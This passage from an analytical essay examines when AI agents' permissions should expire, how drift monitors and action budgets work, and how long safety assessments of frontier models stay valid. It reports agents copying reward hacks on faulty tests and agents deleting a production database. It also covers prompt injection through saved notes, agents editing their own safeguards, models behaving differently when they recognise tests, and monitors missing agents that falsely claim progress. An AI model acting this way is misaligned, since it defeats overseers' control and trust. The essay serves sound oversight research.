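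That is a best case, because it assumes the check catches every error and the two attempts are independent. GPT-5's pattern suggests many second attempts will fail for the same reason as the first. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. They thought an independent reviewer who read the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, but they did not rerun the agents to test this.

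### Keeping tasks short or making them longer

A longer time horizon makes an agent more reliable on tasks of a given length. On METR's logistic curve, the odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/h)^β, where h is the time horizon, so they fall as h rises. If β is 1, doubling the horizon halves the odds. The table shows failure rates for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and for its successor a year later, assuming the horizon grows tenfold, as it would at METR's latest rate.

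| Curve | One-hour task now | One-hour task in a year | Ten-hour task in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.6% | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 18% | 5% | 18% |

High-reliability horizons grow too. If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon must double 6.1 times to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. On the logistic curve with a β of 0.6, it must double 11 times, which takes 40 months.

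All of this assumes that the slope stays the same as models improve. But the slope implied by OpenAI's internal results fell between March and October. Extending the curves for those results down to 15-minute tasks gives a failure rate of 23% in March and 19% in October. If the slope hadn't changed, the October rate would have been 10%.

The last column of the table shows what happens if people use the whole gain to delegate longer tasks. When t and h both grow tenfold, t/h stays the same, and so does the failure rate. If people instead make tasks only five times as long while the horizon grows tenfold, the odds of failure halve at a β of 1.

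If the failure rate stays the same as tasks get longer, the expected loss of work also stays the same, but it comes in fewer, larger failures. Suppose a user delegates 120 hours of work and 7.7% of tasks fail. With one-hour tasks, the user can expect about nine failures, each losing an hour of work, while with ten-hour tasks, they can expect about one failure that loses ten hours.

A failure in a ten-hour task takes more work to sort out than one in a short task, especially if the error came early and the agent built on it for hours. METR similarly argues about automation that even if an agent with twice the horizon needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix. A longer task also gives an agent that can change other systems more time to make changes based on a mistake.

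Longer tasks also give the user less evidence about how often the agent fails. A user who delegates those 120 hours as one-hour tasks will almost certainly see several failures and learn roughly how often to expect them. If the ​work is delegated as 12 ten-hour tasks instead, the user has a 38% chance of seeing no failures, and may then take the perfect record as a reason to delegate something even longer.

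## When should an agent's permission expire?

An agent's permission should expire after a set number of actions, or sooner if the agent or its job changes in a way that the person who granted the permission did not allow for. Many permissions instead last for a fixed time, for a whole session, or until somebody remembers to cancel them.

Expiry matters more as tasks get longer, because the agent and its surroundings are much more likely to change in a week than in five minutes.

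### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a developer approves an agent on Monday to tidy a code repository. The agent may read the code, edit files on a separate branch (a copy that doesn't affect users) and run tests on the developer's computer. It has done similar jobs well. On Friday it is still running, but a lot has changed since the developer approved it.

| What changed | Example | Why Monday's approval may not cover it |
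|---|---|---|
| Memory | On Tuesday the agent saves a note, copied from a program's output, that one folder of tests is obsolete | The note can affect every later decision, and nobody has checked it |
| Model | On Wednesday the provider switches to a newer model | The developer's experience is with the old model |
| Tools | On Thursday a colleague connects a testing service run by another company | Running the tests now sends code outside the company |
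| Data | Another team adds customer records to the repository | Permission to read files now covers private data |
| Other agents | The agent hands part of the job to two helpers | The developer has never evaluated the helpers |
| Purpose | On Friday the developer wants the tidied code released to users | Undoing a release is much harder than undoing an edit on a branch |

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) groups such changes into six overlapping classes. The table leaves out one of them, changes to the safeguards. If the agent can edit its own approval rules or turn off logging, the safeguards that made it safe to grant permission on Monday may be gone by Friday.

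The permission a job needs can change while the agent stays the same. An agent that makes edits on Monday can publish a release on Friday with the same model, memory and tools, but the release has more serious consequences. Many other changes are harmless, so cancelling the agent's permission after every change would be wasteful. Replacing an online test with a local one, for example, reduces the access the agent needs.

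Saved notes deserve particular suspicion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models don't reliably separate their instructions from other text they read. A sentence in a web page or an error message can therefore redirect an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent saves that sentence to memory, the sentence can affect later sessions too.

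### The influence of other agents

An agent can also behave differently because of the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returns the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish.

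When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had passed. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In networks where honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

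The network figures alone can't prove that exposure caused the cheating, because Vaid planted only one cheater per network and didn't control which other neighbours cheated. The smaller experiments are better evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. They also show that rejecting a cheat doesn't stop it spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

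The effect of seeing a cheat accepted seems to last mainly within the same conversation. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is a reason to start a new session from time to time during a long job, even if the permission is still valid.

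These results may not apply to every agent. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which model cheats more may depend on the set-up.

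Agents can also cheat when no one has planted a cheater among them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study of how agents collaborate on mathematical proofs. The researchers were not trying to study cheating, and their instructions forbade it. The agents shared a library of accepted work, much like Vaid's record.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from three real incidents that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. A developer who has tested the repository agent only by itself therefore has little evidence about how it will behave alongside other agents.

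### How people grant permission

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned these requests off in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users seem to have moved from approving each action to intervening when something went wrong.

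The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

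People are giving agents longer jobs and running more of them at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave its Codex agent a task that would take a person over an hour. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), 28.6% of OpenAI's own workers regularly oversaw five or more agents at a time. The heaviest 1% of users there got at least 71 hours of agent work a day, which takes about three agents running 24 hours a day. That figure was up 88% since April.

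Many permissions have no end date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost everything. The rules stay in the settings file when the model or the job changes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

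### Does reliance track ability?

People seem to rely on agents more as the agents improve. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while staff interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But among users in general, the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product all contributed.

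Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts turns of about 42 minutes with METR's five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The real gap may be much smaller, because agents work fast and a 42-minute turn could contain several hours of human work. People who give an agent jobs well below its 50% horizon may also just be careful.

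Routine approvals are weak evidence that people have judged an agent correctly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which might be sensible if nearly all the requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers became less likely to stop the agent although they had no evidence that it had become safer.

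The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support an automated alternative to these requests. But a drop from 17% to 5% within the same study is harder to explain by the testers' carelessness or Anthropic's motive.

A laboratory study suggests that trust in one system may also depend on experience with others. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a screen for hidden objects with automated partners of differing ability. Their trust depended partly on the order in which they met better and worse partners, and the researchers suspect that recent experience counts for more. If coding agents have the same effect, good results from one model could raise trust in the next before anyone has tested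 it. Each search lasted only 20 seconds, so this is weak evidence about week-long jobs.

### When an old permission still holds

Even people who judged an agent's ability perfectly would not know whether an old permission was still valid. Zhang and Zhang use the term "authorization continuity" for the problem of deciding whether a permission still holds after the agent or its circumstances change, and how much the agent may do afterwards.

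An agent's competence is evidence that it will use its access effectively, but not that it can resist a malicious instruction, that a new tool has only the effects of the old one, or that a helper it uses should have the same access. A newer model may be better at tidying code but also easier to trick into publishing it.

Past success has the same limits, and the record of it may come from the session that would receive more access. If the repository agent can edit the tests, its record of passing them is a poor reason to give it more access.

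Zhang and Zhang would have the developer settle two things on Monday. One is a ceiling, B, the full set of effects the agent may ever have under this permission. The other is a list of the changes the permission can survive, which they call a transition envelope. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority P can shrink at any time, and it can grow if the agent meets conditions set in advance. Whatever authority the system proposes, the agent gets only the part that lies under the ceiling:

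P = P(proposed) ∩ B.

For example, the ceiling might cover reading code, editing the branch, running local tests and uploading the branch for colleagues to review. At first the agent can do all of these except upload. After a colleague has approved 20 of its changes, it can upload too. Releasing the code is outside the ceiling, so however well the agent does, it can't earn permission for that without a new grant from the developer.

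The list of changes works separately from the ceiling. Suppose the list allows new notes in memory but not new models or online tools. When the testing service appears on Thursday, the system suspends the permission before the agent's next significant action, even if that action is an ordinary edit that the ceiling allows.

The table shows how this approach compares with simpler rules for the same week.

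| Rule | New model | New testing service | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for the session | Agent carries on | Agent carries on | Agent can release |
| Permission ends if the tools change | Agent carries on | Permission ends | No check for the change of task |
| Permission ends if anything changes | Permission ends, as it already would have after Tuesday's note | Permission ends | Permission ends |
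| Developer approves every action | Developer keeps getting requests | Developer keeps getting requests | Developer gets a request |
| Fixed ceiling and list of changes | System suspends the permission | System suspends the permission | System refuses |

Zhang and Zhang prove that under certain conditions no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling. The proof is a chain of inclusions:

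actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B.

An external monitor that the agent cannot alter must check every significant action. Any helpers the agent uses must stay within the same limit as the agent.

Monitoring is most likely to fail when a tool's actual effects differ from the requested ones. If a tool described as "run tests" also uploads the code, the monitor may approve a request that looks harmless but has a harmful result. Preventing this requires technical controls on what the tool can do, such as blocking its network access.

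The proof also guarantees no limit tighter than the ceiling. If the agent can produce the evidence that activates more of its authority, a manipulated agent may be able to activate all of it. The developer should therefore set the ceiling as if the agent had all its authority from the start, unless the evidence comes from something the agent can't control, such as an independent test or a person's approval.

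Nobody has tested the scheme in practice. Zhang and Zhang propose running the same tasks with controlled changes and measuring how often old permissions persist, agents exceed their original limits, harmless changes cause a suspension and users have to approve again. The last two rates will probably decide whether anyone uses the scheme. Raising the ceiling reduces interruptions to useful work but weakens the protection.

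### Keeping to the task

An agent can stay under its ceiling and still stop doing the job it was given. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) treats trust as bounded authorization. When someone delegates a task, they authorize a role, a goal and a basis of evidence. The repository agent would step outside its role by inspecting password files and abandon its goal by redesigning the product. If it deleted a folder because of Tuesday's unchecked note, it would be acting without adequate evidence.

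Each step of a drifting run may look reasonable on its own. In tests by He and colleagues, the best of nine measures that examine one step at a time scored 73% at telling normal runs from drifting ones, where guessing would score 50%. When a language model instead rated the same runs for role, goal and evidence, the score was at least 97%.

They then built a monitor that works while the agent is running. A language model describes each step in a fixed format, and ordinary code turns the description into three scores for how far the agent has strayed. The code combines these into one deviation u for the step and keeps a running total s:

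s(now) = γ × s(before) + u(now),

where γ is below 1, so older deviations gradually count for less. If γ were 0.9, a single deviation of 0.2 would soon fade, but the same deviation at every step would push the total towards 2. The monitor can therefore react to many small departures, none of which would raise an alarm by itself.

With the two larger language models tested, the monitor scored above 93% on runs that drifted away from the task. This score combines the share of drifting runs it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. It raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of normal runs. It did much worse when an agent kept doing plausible work after finishing, or claimed progress on weak evidence. The median score on such runs was 18% across the nine combinations of model and task set. The best results came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that the job is done. Tidying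 code may be harder to monitor, since there is no clear point at which a repository is tidy enough.

The runs were also short, averaging about eight steps. If the monitor wrongly flagged 4.2% of eight-step stretches, it would raise about four false alarms in an 800-step job and have about a 1% chance of raising none. This estimate uses the worst rate for the two larger models and assumes the stretches are independent, but it shows why good results on short runs don't settle whether the monitor would be usable for a week.

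### Speed and expiry

Most computer systems limit a permission by time. If someone steals a password or an agent starts misbehaving, the damage can continue until the permission expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the exposure as

unauthorized actions = speed × time until expiry.

In the minute before a permission expires, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000. If agents become twice as fast, or a user runs twice as many on the same permission, the expiry time must halve to keep the number of possible requests the same. Anthropic makes a similar point about institutions in general, which it says assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

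Parakhin proposes limiting the number of actions rather than the time. A permission might be good for 50 actions, after which the agent has to ask a central service for a new one. If someone has withdrawn the permission in the meantime, the service refuses. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it. For an agent that makes 100 requests a second, a time limit would have to be half a second to give the same protection.

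Parakhin simulated an agent that takes 100 actions per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and counted its actions after the withdrawal.

| How the permission ends | What limits the damage | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expires after 60 ticks | Speed × expiry time | 6,000 |
| Agent checks every 23 ticks | Speed × (message delay + checking interval) | 2,400 |
| Central service notifies the agent, with a delay of 5 ticks | Speed × message delay | 500 |
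| Runs out after 50 actions | Size of the budget | 50 |

These results confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how well the method would work in a real company. The overhead looks modest. An agent with a budget of 50 has to contact the service once every 50 actions, or 2% of the time, and an agent with a budget of ten has to do so 10% of the time.

A budget limits how many actions an agent can take but not how much harm each can do. Parakhin mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database, which can take a single command. The budget therefore needs a ceiling on the harm per action that rules out such commands. It should also have a time limit, because an agent that sits idle over a weekend uses none of its 50 actions while its surroundings change.

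### Permission passed on to other agents

Withdrawing a permission is harder once an agent has shared it. If the repository agent gives its two helpers their own access, cancelling the first agent's permission may leave theirs working. Somebody has to know which agents received access, and the cancellation has to reach them all. Parakhin quotes the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, as calling this problem "largely unsolved" for chains of agents that can pass on narrower permissions without contacting the original issuer.

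Parakhin also simulated a bank in which ten agents shared access through a chain three levels deep. The agents took about 15 unauthorized actions on average when the cancellation was sent out immediately, compared with about 30 under a fixed expiry time and about 32 under an action budget. The budget had no advantage because the agents acted only about once every two ticks. Each agent also had its own allowance, so the total could vary a lot.

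An agent with helpers can therefore exceed its action limit. If the repository agent has a budget of 50 actions and gives each of its two helpers another 50, the three of them can take 150 actions after the developer withdraws the permission. To keep the total at 50, they would have to share one budget. Zhang and Zhang would also give each helper only the access it needs for its part of the job.

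No method of withdrawing permission makes an agent forget what it has already read. If a helper agent has copied customer records into its working notes, cancelling its access to the repository leaves those notes in place. The developer also has to delete the notes or shut the helper down.

### How often should an agent ask?

Short-lived permissions would be exhausting if a person had to renew each one. Suppose the repository agent takes 5,000 actions during the week. The person would have to answer 5,000 requests if each approval covered one action, and still 100 if each covered 50. Anthropic's testers were already missing about 95% of dangerous commands after 50 requests.

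Most renewals don't need a person, though. Software can check that nobody has withdrawn the permission and that the model and tools are still the ones the developer approved. In the example, the developer would only have to decide about the new model, the testing service and the release.

A person could also be required to approve actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, although it relied on Claude to classify them. At that rate, 5,000 actions would include about 40 irreversible ones. An agent that edits only a branch should take far fewer.

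Automated review can handle some of the rest. Auto mode, the classifier that now reviews Claude Code's actions by default on most individual and team plans, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study (937 of 1,053). The testers stopped only six that auto mode missed, so having both review every command would have blocked almost no more than auto mode alone. Auto mode's results also didn't get worse as sessions went on.

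The classifier still missed 11% of commands that Anthropic had chosen because they were clearly dangerous. The classifier is part of the agent's surroundings, and Anthropic keeps changing it. These updates can also make earlier evidence out of date, even when the agent stays the same.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. This favours asking users a few questions about large choices over many about small ones.

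### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think that fully autonomous agents should not be developed, even if their permissions expire. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define these agents as systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They argue that the risks to people increase as people give up more control. Errors can build up over many steps, and an agent with broad access can combine individually safe actions into a harmful one. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

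They consider the reply that fully autonomous systems could help us understand intelligence, make up for human error or solve global problems such as hunger. They answer that even a very general AI should leave people some control, and they see no clear benefit in removing it completely.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as a constraint. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so a ban on that alone would rule out much of the software work people already delegate. But the repository agent would count as semi-autonomous if its ceiling held in practice. The argument is strongest against agents whose stated limits don't restrict them in practice, including those whose owners approve every request.

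Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems, but a developer facing the fiftieth permission request of the day usually lacks such independent evidence. For human control to work in the repository example, the developer would need some on Wednesday, such as the new model's results on a few tidying jobs with known answers.

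## How long does a safety assessment stay valid?

A safety assessment stays valid only while the facts it relies on remain true, and each new model can change them. METR published evaluations of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos between June and November 2026. It published a fuller assessment, based on newer information, before the last of these evaluations came out.

### The argument from inability

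The simplest argument that a system is safe is that it can't yet do the harmful thing. A developer who can show this doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals or how well the safeguards work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, relied partly on this argument. Anthropic could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were far enough below certain thresholds. Once a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place before releasing it.

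The argument can fail for one danger and still work for another. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes the model's capabilities and safeguards. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It therefore relies on safeguards, such as classifiers that screen incoming requests, and considers the remaining risk low but not negligible.

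For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic still bases its safety argument on what Mythos 5.1 cannot do. The model produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic concluded that it could not replace the scarce specialists such work requires.

Inability is hard to prove, because an agent that nearly always fails may still succeed occasionally. Someone who wants dependable work needs to know the 99% horizon, but someone who wants to rule out harm needs to look at the other end of the success curve, since an agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts may get many attempts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the four curves used earlier to estimate reliability give these 5% horizons:

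| Success curve | 5% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 138 hours |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 228 hours |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | about 1,600 hours |

The last figure is nearly ten working months. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can't show which curve is right at these lengths. A flatter curve makes it harder to rule out success on very long jobs.

### Growth since the test

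By the earlier growth formula, with the doubling time T in months, the horizon of the leading agents grows over a gap of g months by a factor of

2^(g/T).

| Time since the test | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

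Part of the gap usually passes before outsiders can read the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered a period ending on 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May. At the latest growth rate, the leading model's time horizon would have grown by about half between those dates.

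A developer can allow for growth by leaving a margin. Suppose that a harmful job requires a horizon m times as long as the leading agents have now. Agents will reach it after

T × log₂ m.

A fourfold margin lasts 14 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and about seven months if it doubles every 3.6 months, the latest rate. But the estimate of a single model's horizon can easily be off by a factor of two. If the true margin is only twofold, it lasts 3.6 months at the latest rate.

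The same formula gives the margin that periodic reports need. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models as of 15 July. The previous report came out in February, so if the next one takes another six months, readers will rely on July's facts until February 2027. Over those seven months, the leading horizon would double at the old rate and nearly quadruple at the latest one.

These factors measure how much has changed since the test, not how much risk there is. If a harmful job requires a horizon a thousand times longer than today's, a threefold increase makes little difference, but if it requires one 10% longer, agents will reach it in about two weeks. The horizon is also measured on software and similar technical tasks, while a particular harm may depend on laboratory knowledge or on what the agent can access. The trend describes successive models, so it doesn't apply when a company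 keeps using the tested model in the same way.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

The first part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things while hiding them from the people in charge. It then argues that severe misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcomes.

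Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

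The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones. When limited capability is the main reason for thinking risk is low, each new model weakens that reason, and better evidence about safeguards or alignment is needed to replace it. METR's review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the date the Risk Report covers. At the latest rate, the leading horizon would have grown about 1.8-fold in that time.

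The doubt about detection would also make a future finding of low risk less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance the risk is low. If Anthropic's methods would lead to a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it isn't, a new finding of low risk should raise the reader's confidence only to 84%.

Anthropic also supports its case with its experience with earlier models, in which it found no severe, pervasive misalignment. This is good evidence if new models resemble old ones. But Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models scale. By September it had found somewhat stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.1 than in previous models, although it judged that these did not raise the risk above the level in the August assessment.

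Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes their behaviour harder to assess. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares results from audits in which an investigator used interpretability tools to inspect each model's internals. The table shows the share of audit transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice.

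| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit would make it look safer than it is. The opposite could also happen, since a model that believes nothing around it is real may take actions it would otherwise avoid.

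### Tests that can't set an upper limit

To show that an agent can't do something, evaluators need tasks that it fails, and they are running out of such tasks for leading models. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not set a limit, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

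METR found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

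Even failing all 38 tasks would have left some doubt, because an agent that succeeds on 7.6% of such tasks has about a 5% chance of doing so. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 tasks, the same number METR would need to measure a 99% horizon.

METR therefore relied partly on the trend. It found that the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. An assessment based on a trend takes little work and is often right, but it can miss a change in the trend. METR later worked inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in a period that included June.

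In the evaluations that followed, information from Anthropic played a larger part.

| Model | METR's own tests | Information from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | 38 hard software tasks and a more open-ended research task | A small amount about capabilities |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | A small number of tasks, during ten working days of access | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview |
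| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Tests including the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher |

METR (2026) says it based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of trends and earlier models, and used its own tests as a complement. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks, relying mainly on the speedrun and what Anthropic told it.

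A company knows things about its models that an outsider can't learn in ten days, so using this information probably makes an assessment more accurate, but it also makes it less independent. METR drafted both summaries, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text. An outside evaluation in a system card doesn't necessarily check whether the company has followed its own rules. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

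Greater access doesn't remove all doubt. During its longer assessment at Anthropic, METR saw evidence that the company then redacted, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Rules for repeating an assessment

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, explaining how the model changes the overall risk, and regularly publishes a Risk Report covering all its models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets rules for the timing and outside review of Risk Reports.

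Testing at release covers each public model before it is six months old, which a half-yearly report can't do, but it misses models that only a company's own staff use. Anthropic's August report does include some unreleased models. Anthropic may also skip the most laborious tests for models that don't advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change the risk assessment.

Early company frameworks also tied new evaluations to growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for them after a fourfold increase, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework called for them after a sixfold increase, or after three months of fine-tuning.

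Whitfill and colleagues estimated that the time horizon grows roughly as effective compute to the power of 0.45. We can use that estimate to compare compute triggers with dates.

| Increase in effective compute | Implied growth in the horizon | Time needed at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 months |
| 4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 months |
| 6 times | 2.2 times | 4.2 months |

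All three levels would trigger a new assessment sooner than a six-month timetable would, and the horizon grows about 3.2-fold in six months. Unlike a fixed date, a compute trigger also adjusts when growth speeds up, but it requires someone to estimate how much algorithms have improved. A trigger based only on hardware would be easier to check, but it would have missed the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which did not come from faster growth in training compute.

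### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

A company can also reassess its models when it measures a particular change in capability. Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for AI that speeds up AI research. It clarified the definition in April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear, and updated the threshold again before the August Risk Report.

According to Cotra, the July policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from automation rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

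This threshold tracks the danger more closely than a date or an amount of compute does, but it is hard to tell when Anthropic has crossed it. In September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 gave these reasons for thinking it had not: Anthropic had seen no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the more senior ones.

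Outsiders who saw more or later evidence were less sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already met it.

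The measurement can't settle the disagreement, because METR's confidence interval for the acceleration includes values both above and below two. Measuring a rate of progress also takes months, since it requires several models, and capabilities keep growing in the meantime. So it makes sense for the rule to include acceleration that Anthropic expects. But the reason Anthropic gave in September concerned only what it had observed.

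Crossing the threshold would not mean that the models were already dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low.

What a company must do after reassessing its models matters as much as when it reassesses them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that the change abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop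 on its own, while Dario Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility.

### Planning without written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working in a chain of thought, which developers can read, or have another model read, to look for dangerous plans. This safeguard depends on another argument from inability, that a model can't plan anything complicated without writing it down.

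*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how much models can do without a chain of thought, using 43 benchmarks from different domains. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Halving three minutes seven times gives about a second and a half, close to the two seconds METR estimated for GPT-2.

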